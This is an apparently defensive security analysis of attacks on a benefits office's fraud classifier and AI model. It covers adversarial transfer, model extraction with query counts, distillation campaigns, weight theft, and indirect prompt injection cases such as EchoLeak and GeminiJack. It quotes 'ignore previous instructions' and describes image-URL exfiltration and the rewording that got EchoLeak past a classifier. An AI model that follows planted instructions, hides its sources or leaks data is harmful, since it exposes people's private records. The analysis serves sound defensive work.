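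Both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the detector they had attacked. Against the other detectors, average success fell to 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the second method. Shared pretraining raised success by about 9 percentage points for AutoAttack and 21 for the second method, after allowing for the other differences. Shared architecture raised it by 22 and 13 points, respectively. Mamede and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a new task doesn't remove the weaknesses it acquired in pretraining. They trained each detector only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

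The office trained its classifier from scratch on its own claims, so the classifier has no public base model. The assistant is more exposed. If the supplier's language model is freely available, an attacker who learns its name, perhaps from a procurement notice, can run their own copy. If the supplier also sells access to the public, the attacker can buy as many queries as they can afford. The attacker can therefore practise on another copy of the model even if the office's copy is isolated, though they would still lack the office's system prompt and documents.

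Language models that accept images are vulnerable to transferred adversarial images, which matters if the assistant reads scans attached to emails. *ADVEDM* (2025) used four public image-and-text models as surrogates to attack commercial models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by roughly 20% and 30% for its two methods, compared with tests in which the attacker knew part of the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whereas an earlier method it cites reached 22% on Google's Bard. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date.

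An attacker who can't test on the target also has to choose a method without knowing how well it will work there. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested one fixed set of attacks on 15 models that accept images. One strategy succeeded 30% to 50% of the time, while another did very well on some models and was unreliable on the rest.

### What weakens a transferred example

Software often changes an input before the model sees it, and this can undo the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that an attacker's change may lose much of its effect because it depends on pixels that the target's processing smooths or ignores. Similarly, if the software handling a claim rounds rents to the nearest 10, changing the rent from 600 to 603 has no effect. The attacker can prepare by choosing changes that survive common kinds of processing, as the second method in Mamede and colleagues'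 tests did.

Retraining can also make an old example useless, because the new model may no longer match the surrogate. Raff and colleagues suggest quarterly retraining for this reason but did not test it. The office retrains once a year, so an example that works in January could keep working until the next version.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, is less dependable against transfer attacks. Richards and colleagues found that it lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points when the surrogate and target shared few classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found limited benefits from adversarial training when the attacker and defender used different datasets.

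According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker crafts them on a surrogate that has had adversarial training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that letting the attacker choose such a surrogate multiplies the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. Tests that use only conventionally trained surrogates may therefore make a system look safer than it is.

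### Changes that a real input cannot make

A claimant can change the model's input only through the form, whereas the formulas assume that the attacker can change each number freely. Following the gradient might mean reducing household size by 0.3, which can't be entered on a form, or lowering rent while raising the ratio of rent to income, which is impossible unless income also falls. Other features, such as the number of previous claims, may come from records that the claimant can't edit.

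Suppose a claimant can change only 15 of the 40 features without contradicting a document or another record. If all features are equally important, even full knowledge of the classifier gives only 15/40, or 37.5%, of the unrestricted effect. With a surrogate that is right about 12 of the 15 and wrong about 3, the effect falls to 9/40, or 22.5%, because each wrong change cancels a right one. That may still be enough for a claim close to the threshold.

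Network intrusion detectors have the same problem. Their inputs are measurements of network traffic, such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size. An attacker can't set all three independently, because the average is the total bytes divided by the number of packets. The altered traffic must also still carry out the intrusion. The data that elShehaby and Matrawy used had 123 features after preparation, including yes-or-no columns for properties such as the protocol, so adding 0.3 to every column would describe traffic that no computer could send.

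Their threat model nevertheless gives the attacker the detector's weights and control over its features. They call such access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query these internal systems. They assume it anyway because a design that holds up against a very strong attacker should also hold up against a weaker one. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but the success rates don't show how likely a real attack is to work. They think simple changes made without gradients are the more practical threat.

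Giving the model fewer features generally made it harder to fool, since the attacker had fewer features to alter. Even at a large ε, the attacker's success rate stayed below 30% against a model with one hidden layer and 30 features, but it exceeded 50% against much deeper models with adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of this robustness to gradient masking, where many of the model's internal gradients are exactly zero, so the attacker can't use them to choose how to change the input. An attacker who takes gradients from a surrogate doesn't need the target's, so the advantage may be smaller against transfer attacks.

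### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can add up over several attempts. Suppose that a blind attempt to fool the office's classifier works 33% of the time. If five attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. At the 7.2% that Mamede and colleagues measured for AutoAttack, the same formula gives about 31%.

Real attempts usually share a surrogate, so they are not independent. If the surrogate is wrong about which answers look honest, it will probably be wrong all five times. If half of all surrogates are good and succeed 60% of the time, and half are bad and succeed 6% of the time, the average is still 33%. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99% with a good surrogate and 27% with a bad one, which averages to 63%. If the surrogate fully determined whether an attempt succeeded, five attempts would have the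 same 33% chance as one.

Using different surrogates helps, but less than it would if their attacks succeeded independently. Mamede and colleagues measured how often at least one altered version of an image fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or its full set of fake training images, which left at least 60 versions of each image. If each version had a 5% chance of success and all were independent, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The measured rate was 64.5%. This is an upper bound for a real attacker, who could reach it only by submitting every version or knowing in advance which one would work.

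Five attempts would take one claimant more than two years, during which the office would retrain the classifier at least twice. A group of five claimants could file on the same day. An officer might recognise a strange claim and investigate, which would end the attempts early.

Payment times give a claimant some indication of the score, so the claimant can repeat answers that led to a quick payment, and change the others or correct the surrogate. The first result therefore turns a blind attack into a decision-only attack with a very small query budget. This feedback is unreliable, though, because an officer may have refused the claim for a reason unrelated to its score.

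## Model extraction under restricted access

A claimant who files two forms a year and never sees a score has little chance of copying the benefits office's classifier. A clerk with the scoring tool has a much better one. How many answers the clerk needs depends on the purpose of the copy:

- Exact parameters: the attacker recovers the numbers inside the model, or some of them.
- A copy that behaves alike: its insides may differ, but it gives the same answers on ordinary inputs. Researchers measure its agreement with the target, which is the share of inputs on which the two models answer alike.
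- A surrogate for evasion: it only has to show which changes to an input would lower the score, so it can be useful even if it judges ordinary claims badly.

A copy can be as accurate as the classifier and still disagree with it on some claims. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on between 90% and 100% of claims, depending on how many mistakes they share.

### Solving for the parameters

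Suppose that the office's classifier is a logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that anyone who sees exact scores can work backwards to the weights. If the score is p, then

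ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + b

The attacker chose the x values and can calculate the left side from the score, which leaves only the 40 weights and the constant b unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so 41 queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. A model with d features requires d + 1 queries.

The simplest way is to score one claim and then change its features one at a time. If adding 100 to the rent moves the score from 0.20 to 0.24, the left side of the equation rises from −1.386 to −1.153, or about 0.234, so each unit of rent adds about 0.0023. The same method works for the other 39 features, and the original claim's score then gives b. An evasion attacker might make the same 41 queries to learn about a single claim, but if the model is a logistic regression, the scores reveal how it treats every claim.

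In practice some features are linked, such as rent and the ratio of rent to income, so the clerk would have to solve the equations together. The clerk can recover weights only for the features the tool lets them vary. More complex models have more unknowns. A small neural network with 40 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units has 841 parameters, and its equations aren't linear, so the attacker has to search for values that fit the model's answers.

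The support analyst who can read the classifier's log could get the same equations from any 41 sufficiently varied lines. This attack requires no queries, so a query limit would not affect it.

### Rounding scores and hiding them

Rounding makes each equation less precise. If the tool shows two decimal places, 0.20 could mean anything from 0.195 to 0.205, and the clerk's estimate of the weight on rent could be wrong by about 25%. But the clerk can reduce this error by changing the rent by a larger amount. Adding 1,000 to the rent would move the score to about 0.72, and the same rounding would then cause an error of at most 2.4%.

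Rounding scores to one decimal place gives more protection. Scores of 0.20 and 0.24 would both appear as 0.2, so the clerk would see no effect from a change that small. The clerk would need to make large changes to every feature, and some features, such as yes-or-no answers, don't allow them.

The office could also hide the score and show only whether a claim goes forward or is sent to an officer. The clerk would then have to find the threshold with the same halving search as in a decision-only evasion attack. For a logistic regression with 40 features, the boundary is a flat surface, and 40 sufficiently varied points fix its position. At ten queries per point, the clerk would need about 400 queries. The resulting copy is slightly imprecise and doesn't reproduce the scores, but it predicts nearly all the decisions.

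Hiding the score makes this attack take about ten times as many queries, but at 200 queries a day it still takes only two days. Hiding the score should help more with a more complex model, because the model's boundary curves and 40 points are no longer enough to describe it.

### Recovering part of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact information about much larger models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model scores every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Its last layer calculates these scores from a shorter list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension.

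Suppose a model scores 50,000 tokens using a list of 2,048 numbers. An attacker sends many different prompts and collects the full set of scores for each. The first 2,048 sets can all be independent, but every later one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, because each set is computed from only 2,048 numbers. The attacker can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting the independent sets. The same data reveals the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

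The commercial services returned scores for only a few of the most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more likely. They boosted different tokens in turn so that each one appeared in the returned list. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

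OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using logit bias and seeing token scores in the same request. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude give customers no token probabilities, Gemini and GPT-4 give the top 20, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service gives the top five.

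The last layer is a small part of a language model, so this attack doesn't produce a working copy. It still gives the benefits office a reason to check what the supplier sends to the office's software. Staff see only text in a chat window, but the software may also receive token probabilities, in which case anyone using its service account would receive them too.

### Training a copy on collected answers

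Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It works on any kind of model and requires no knowledge of the teacher's internals. The goal is for the student to behave like the teacher, though their parameters may be very different.

If the office limits each staff account to 200 queries a day, one account can make 50,000 queries in a year of 250 working days. Many of the extraction papers in Grosse and colleagues' survey assumed a number of queries in that range. About a third assumed no more than 1,000, which the clerk could make in five days.

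Copying a language model's knowledge of one subject may take relatively few queries. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tested budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries against GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law. The simulated attacker picked names and concepts from each answer, then asked about those for which its own smaller model's uncertainty was highest.

| Attack | Queries | Working days at 200 a day |
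|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 40 features, exact scores | 41 | 1 |
| The same model, decisions only | about 400 | 2 |
| Knowledge of one subject, in Dai and Dong's tests | 100 to 2,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Everything one account can ask in a year | 50,000 | 250 |

A stricter limit helps only against the slower attacks. At 20 queries a day, the annual total falls to 5,000, but the clerk still finishes the 41-query attack on the third day. Retraining also helps mainly against slow attacks, since a clerk who spent a year copying the classifier would finish at about the time the office replaced it.

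Dai and Dong also tested a defence that wastes the attacker's queries. When a series of questions looks like extraction, the service adds references to obscure facts that are true but useless for the task. An attacker who follows them up uses more queries on similarly useless facts. This reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers to ordinary users less accurate. The defence works best against attackers who base each question on the previous answer, and an attacker can delay the defence by splitting the questions among several sessions.

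### Detecting extraction from the queries

A single extraction query may look like ordinary work, but thousands of them together may not. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, compared batches of 1,500 queries with past queries from normal users. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

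D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the normal batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both batches come from the same kind of users, D is close to zero. The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of D across many pairs of normal batches, so the detector needed no examples of attacks.

They tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal queries. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. When they mixed the two, the results depended on the attacker's share:

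| Attacker's share of the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

An older test based on Mahalanobis distance caught 70.5% of attack batches at the 5% share, but raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal ones. Detection also depended on batch size. On five of the pairings, batches of 100 queries revealed only 4.8% of attacks at the 10% share, compared with 93.6% for batches of 1,500.

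When the attacker in one test chose queries that looked more normal, detection of batches with a 5% attacker share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. A greater danger is that the "normal" history already contains an attack. When 5% of that history was attack queries, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal batches and caught almost none of the batches with a 5% attacker share. An office could have this problem if it switched on such a detector after a clerk had been copying the model for months.

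The method can be applied to the assistant by batching all staff queries together or by batching each account's queries separately. Suppose that each of the 400 staff normally asks 20 questions a day. A clerk who asks 200 would account for about 2.4% of the combined traffic, less than the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested. If each account were batched separately, nearly all of the clerk's queries would be attack queries, and a batch would fill in eight working days. Separate batches are therefore much better for catching one insider.

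They may also cause more false alarms than they did in the tests. If staff fill about 1,300 batches a year, a rate of 0.3% means about four false alarms a year. But the normal batches in the tests were drawn at random from the same pool as the history, and an officer who handles only housing claims asks a narrower range of questions than the office as a whole.

The detector works on text, so the office couldn't use it unchanged on the classifier's claims. The office could more simply check each request against the case-handling system, since every genuine request should match a case there and most of the clerk's made-up claims would not.

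Monitoring each account separately fails when one attacker controls many accounts and sends only a few queries from each. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against this. A generative model uses random numbers to vary its answers. The defence gives different accounts the same random numbers for similar questions, so extra accounts yield many repeated or related answers. If an attacker makes T queries from each of K accounts and trains a copy of the model on the answers, the gap between the copy's error on those answers and its error on new ones would normally shrink in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the simplest version of the defence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. An attacker with 50 accounts therefore loses the roughly sevenfold reduction in this gap that the extra accounts would normally provide.

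This defence suits a public service better than an internal one. It keeps the answers to any single account as useful as before, which is good for ordinary customers but means it doesn't stop a clerk working alone. Nor can it protect the office's classifier, which gives the same claim the same score every time and so has no randomness to share.

### Whether anyone would want the copy

Raff and colleagues consider model theft through queries unrealistic in most cases, because building a model is usually easier than stealing one. A copy is at best as good as the original, so the thief stays behind the owner. They point out that volunteers reproduced much of the ability of an early GPT model and released their version for free a year after Microsoft paid for exclusive use.

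They also discuss an experiment that copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Such services support more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times and finding real sentences in each language to translate. They argue that a thief facing that much work might as well build a translation system.

Since then, AI developers have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An attacker who keeps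 copying the latest version may accept being slightly behind it.

OpenAI described a different technique in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026. The attackers wanted the hidden reasoning that the model produces before it answers. The service sends this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form so that a later request can include it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one method was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to decrypt it, so the attackers didn't have to break the encryption themselves.

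The Tribune reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* that OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Users averaged about four requests each, far too few for a limit of 200 a day to matter. OpenAI later said it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, an attack that recovered reasoning from an earlier request worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

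The attributions are less certain than the counts. OpenAI linked a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), an advisory from three US agencies, supports the developers' general account. But it wrongly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1, which came out in early 2025, before GPT-5's release that August.

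Even if some attributions are wrong, these reports weaken the claim that nobody would copy a model by querying it. They show less about internal models, since all of these campaigns targeted services that anyone could sign up for, and the copiers wanted general abilities such as coding and reasoning. The number of queries alone wouldn't rule out an internal attack. In a year, three staff accounts each making 200 queries a day could match the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, although matching the 13 million attributed to MiniMax would take 260 accounts.

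The value of extracting an internal model depends on what it holds that an attacker couldn't get more easily elsewhere. The office's assistant holds very little of this kind, because its language model belongs to a supplier that may also sell access to the public. The office's files are valuable, but a dishonest clerk would get at them by asking the assistant about particular people, without copying the model.

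The office trained the classifier on years of real claims with officers' decisions. Nobody outside has comparable data, so a fraud ring can't easily build its own version, and Raff and colleagues' argument is weaker here. They limit one part of the argument to models trained only on public data without personal information. The classifier has almost no value as a product, since only this office scores these claims. But the ring could use a copy as a surrogate for evasion, so it might pay a clerk for 41 scores.

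Other organisations hold models with more commercial value, such as a bank's trading model or a drug company's model of how molecules behave. Distillers also plainly want new models that an AI developer lets only its staff use, judging by how quickly MiniMax switched to Claude's latest version.

### Stealing the weight file

An attacker who can copy a model's weights file doesn't need extraction, because the file already gives them an exact copy of the model. Query limits, rounding and detectors don't prevent this theft. Raff and colleagues mention a similar exposure at a face-recognition company, where anyone could download the code and training data because a web service was badly configured.

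The size of a model's file affects how hard it is to steal. A language model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If egress controls limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, sending the file out would take about 23 days, giving the owner time to notice. The same limit would not protect a logistic regression with 40 features, because its 41 parameters would fit in a text message.

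Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that an organisation should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
3. Organised criminal groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

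They judged that no organisation could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers don't always report their security on RAND's scale. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 under its own ASL-3 standard, it aimed them at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That is closest to RAND's level 3, though the scales don't match exactly. One of the protections limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

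The benefits office has little reason to prepare for a state agency trying to steal its fraud classifier. But its data team and IT administrators can all read the weights, so securing the file against outsiders would not stop a dishonest member of either group from copying it.

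## Hostile content that reaches an isolated system

Anyone with an email address can get text to the benefits office's assistant, because it searches the office's stored incoming mail. The office's own mail server carries the message across the network boundary, so the sender doesn't have to breach it. Claim forms, landlords' invoices, support tickets and web pages can bring in text the same way. An air gap doesn't prevent this if someone carries the day's mail across on a drive.

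A claimant who alters a form can change the numbers the classifier receives, but the classifier can only return a score. With indirect prompt injection, an email can influence what the assistant does next, including which files it opens, because a language model can follow written instructions.

### How an email can lead to a data theft

The attacker first plants instructions where the model will read them. A claimant might use an email, an attached letter or the "other information" box on the claim form. It helps to hide the instructions from officers, for example by using tiny type, but this isn't always necessary because an officer who relies on summaries may never read the original.

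The assistant then has to retrieve the planted text. It certainly will if an officer asks for a summary of that email. If the officer asks a general question, search software chooses which passages to give the model. The software usually turns the question and every stored passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and ranks the passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

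Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. A value close to 1 means the question and passage are about much the same thing. The software might give the model the five best matches. An email about student housing costs could therefore reach the model whenever an officer asks about that subject, even months after the email arrived.

Next, the model has to treat the planted text as an instruction. The software can label the retrieved passages as outside content, but the labels are also just text, so they can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in those passages.

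If an assistant follows an instruction in hostile content, the damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises mail can produce a false summary. One that can search files can find other people's records, and one with tools may be able to send messages or make payments.

To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to send it out. Email is an obvious route if the assistant can send it, but a web address is enough. Suppose the assistant's answer includes an image stored on the attacker's server, and the image's address ends with a claimant's name. The officer's browser requests the image automatically, and the attacker finds the name in the server's log. The data leaves from the officer's computer, not the machine that runs the model.

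### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The official register of software flaws lists the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711.

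The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. They didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many workplace topics in one long message. The planted instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its current input and put it in a web address in its answer.

The attack got past four safeguards:

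| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block content that contains instructions for an AI | The instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Remove links to outside websites from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| List of allowed sites | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
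| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | Copilot followed an instruction not to mention the email |

The email entered the organisation legitimately. The violation occurred when text from an outsider directed Copilot to use information that only the employee could open. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and argues that an email from outside should have no influence over internal data.

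*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The paper adds that Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images used in the attack from incoming outside content. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

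Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. A customer could have been exposed even if only its staff had access to Copilot. The benefits office would likewise depend on its supplier for any safeguard built into the assistant.

Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product. Microsoft found no affected customers and no sign that criminals had used the flaw. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post about Ravia's article, Willison (2025) points out that researchers had already demonstrated similar thefts in a dozen products. These thefts depend on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one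 of them prevents the theft.

### GeminiJack

Google's Gemini Enterprise, which answers employees' questions from company mail, calendars and documents, had a similar flaw. Noma Security found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker planted instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that an employee's routine search was then enough to trigger the attack.

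The data left through the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Noma's research lead told the news site TechNadu that Google had not filtered such images out of the answers. His team never measured how much data one image could carry, but they extracted long emails.

Noma described the problem as an architectural weakness, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google's response included separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a search platform that had the same weakness.

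### Attacks by real attackers

EchoLeak and GeminiJack show that these attacks can work, but not how often anyone tries them. The best counts come from the public web, where researchers can search for planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large crawl from October 2025, for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They also used two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Within the crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

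| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. The closest parallel to a benefits claim is a group of 48 injections that promoted job candidates, apparently to influence the software employers use to screen applicants. Those applicants, like benefit claimants, can submit text to an internal system that they can't query.

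Google ran a similar search on several crawls and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like experiments or pranks. Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported injections with more harmful aims in March 2026. Of the injections in its data, 14.2% were meant to destroy data and 9.5% were meant to get past AI content checks. One web page advertising a scam contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. The company sells protection against these attacks, and the percentages cover only what its own systems detected.

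There is less evidence about email, since researchers can't search other people's mailboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both their recipients and the recipients' AI assistants. This shows that attackers now use email as well as websites, but not how common such emails are.

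*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites in July with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

Finding only 13 data-theft attempts on the web is weak evidence that office AI systems are safe. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they would have missed an injection worded like ordinary business email, as EchoLeak's was. An attacker who wants a particular organisation's files also has little reason to put the instructions on a public website when they could email them to the organisation.

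More public bodies are also becoming possible targets. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* covers a prompt injection report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. It cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

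### The assistant with and without egress control

Suppose that a claimant wants to read a neighbour's case file and sends the office 50 emails with planted instructions. Let r be the chance that the assistant retrieves a given email, c the chance that the model then follows the instructions, and e the chance that the data gets out. For each email,

chance of theft = r × c × e

Say that r is 0.5 and c is 0.04. If the office has no egress control, officers' browsers will load images from any server, so e might be 0.9. Each email then has a 1.8% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is

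1 − 0.982⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60

If egress control reduces e to 0.05, the chance falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the emails as independent. Fifty emails based on one idea tend to fail together, as repeated evasion attempts do, so the true chances would probably be lower.

Now suppose the claimant only wants the assistant to describe a false document as verified. No data has to leave the office, so e drops out of the formula. With the same r and c, each email has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is about 64%, whether or not the office controls egress.

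| What the attacker wants | Without egress control | With egress control |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's file, through an image or link | Possible | Blocked, unless an allowed service passes the data on |
| Another person's details, in a reply that staff send | Possible | Possible |
| A false summary of their own documents | Possible | Possible |
| A false note in a case file | Possible if staff save the summary | Possible if staff save the summary |

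The office can't assume that e is zero, because egress rules normally have exceptions. EchoLeak sent data through a Microsoft service on the list of allowed sites. The Center for Internet Security describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant sent cloud-service passwords to an outside address that Google's Antigravity coding tool allowed by default. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a theft of work tickets and internal documents from Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, despite a control that organisations could use to restrict its web searches. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, ran that test itself.

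Replies to claimants are another exception. The assistant drafts them, and an officer sends them through the ordinary mail system, which cannot block them. An officer would probably notice a neighbour's full case history in a draft but might miss a single detail from it.

The attacker may not need the detail to appear. nccdavid describes oracle attacks, in which someone who can't see a model's output learns from a visible side effect. Here, the attacker could plant an instruction to begin the draft with "Dear" if the neighbour has an open claim and "Hello" if not. The attacker learns the answer to one yes-or-no question per reply, so this is far slower than stealing a file. It also fails if officers always write their own greetings.

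A false summary can also outlast the conversation that produced it. If an officer saves it to the case file, the assistant may retrieve it months later as the office's own record, with no sign that an outsider influenced it. If an officer then approves the claim, the decision becomes a label in the classifier's next training set. The Center for Internet Security warns that injected text can persist in a database or mailbox and affect later sessions and other applications.

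An injection can also spread. In a demonstration called Morris II, an email assistant stored a malicious message and then wrote new emails that contained the same instructions along with private data. Officers at the benefits office check every draft, which makes this harder. If the office let the assistant answer routine mail automatically, one infected message could reach other organisations without anyone reading it.

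### Training, formatting and filters

Developers train language models to give more weight to instructions from the operator and user than to text in a document, and also train them on examples of attacks. Operators can add spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. Unit 42 says that training reduces known injection threats "to some extent", and the Center for Internet Security concludes that training alone isn't enough. Gavish (2026) likewise says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can't solve injection once and move on.

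How software presents a document also affects whether a model follows an injection in it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, using injections from the web and four ways of presenting a page. On plain text, some smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, such as the tags that mark headings and comments, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Keeping the tags has few drawbacks other than longer inputs, which take more computing. But most of these injections were crude, so an attacker who worked on the wording would probably succeed more often.

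Developers sometimes publish injection success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. A low rate can add up over repeated attempts, as it does for evasion. At 1% per attempt, 50 independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. The office should also check whether the testers kept adapting their attacks to the defence, and whether the tested model had access to files and tools like the office's.

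EchoLeak shows why adaptive testing matters. Microsoft's classifier would probably have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs reworded the email as a request to a colleague, and the classifier let it through. A filter's score on a fixed collection of old attacks doesn't measure how well it handles an attacker who knows the filter exists. According to nccdavid, a second model that watches the first is useful as an extra layer but inadequate as the main defence.

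Stricter filters also block more legitimate mail. A claimant may well write, "Please send all the documents about my case to my new address," which is a normal request but looks a lot like an injection. If the office receives 1,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly stops 0.5% of them, it blocks five legitimate emails a day, or 1,250 over 250 working days, and some of those will come from people who urgently need money.

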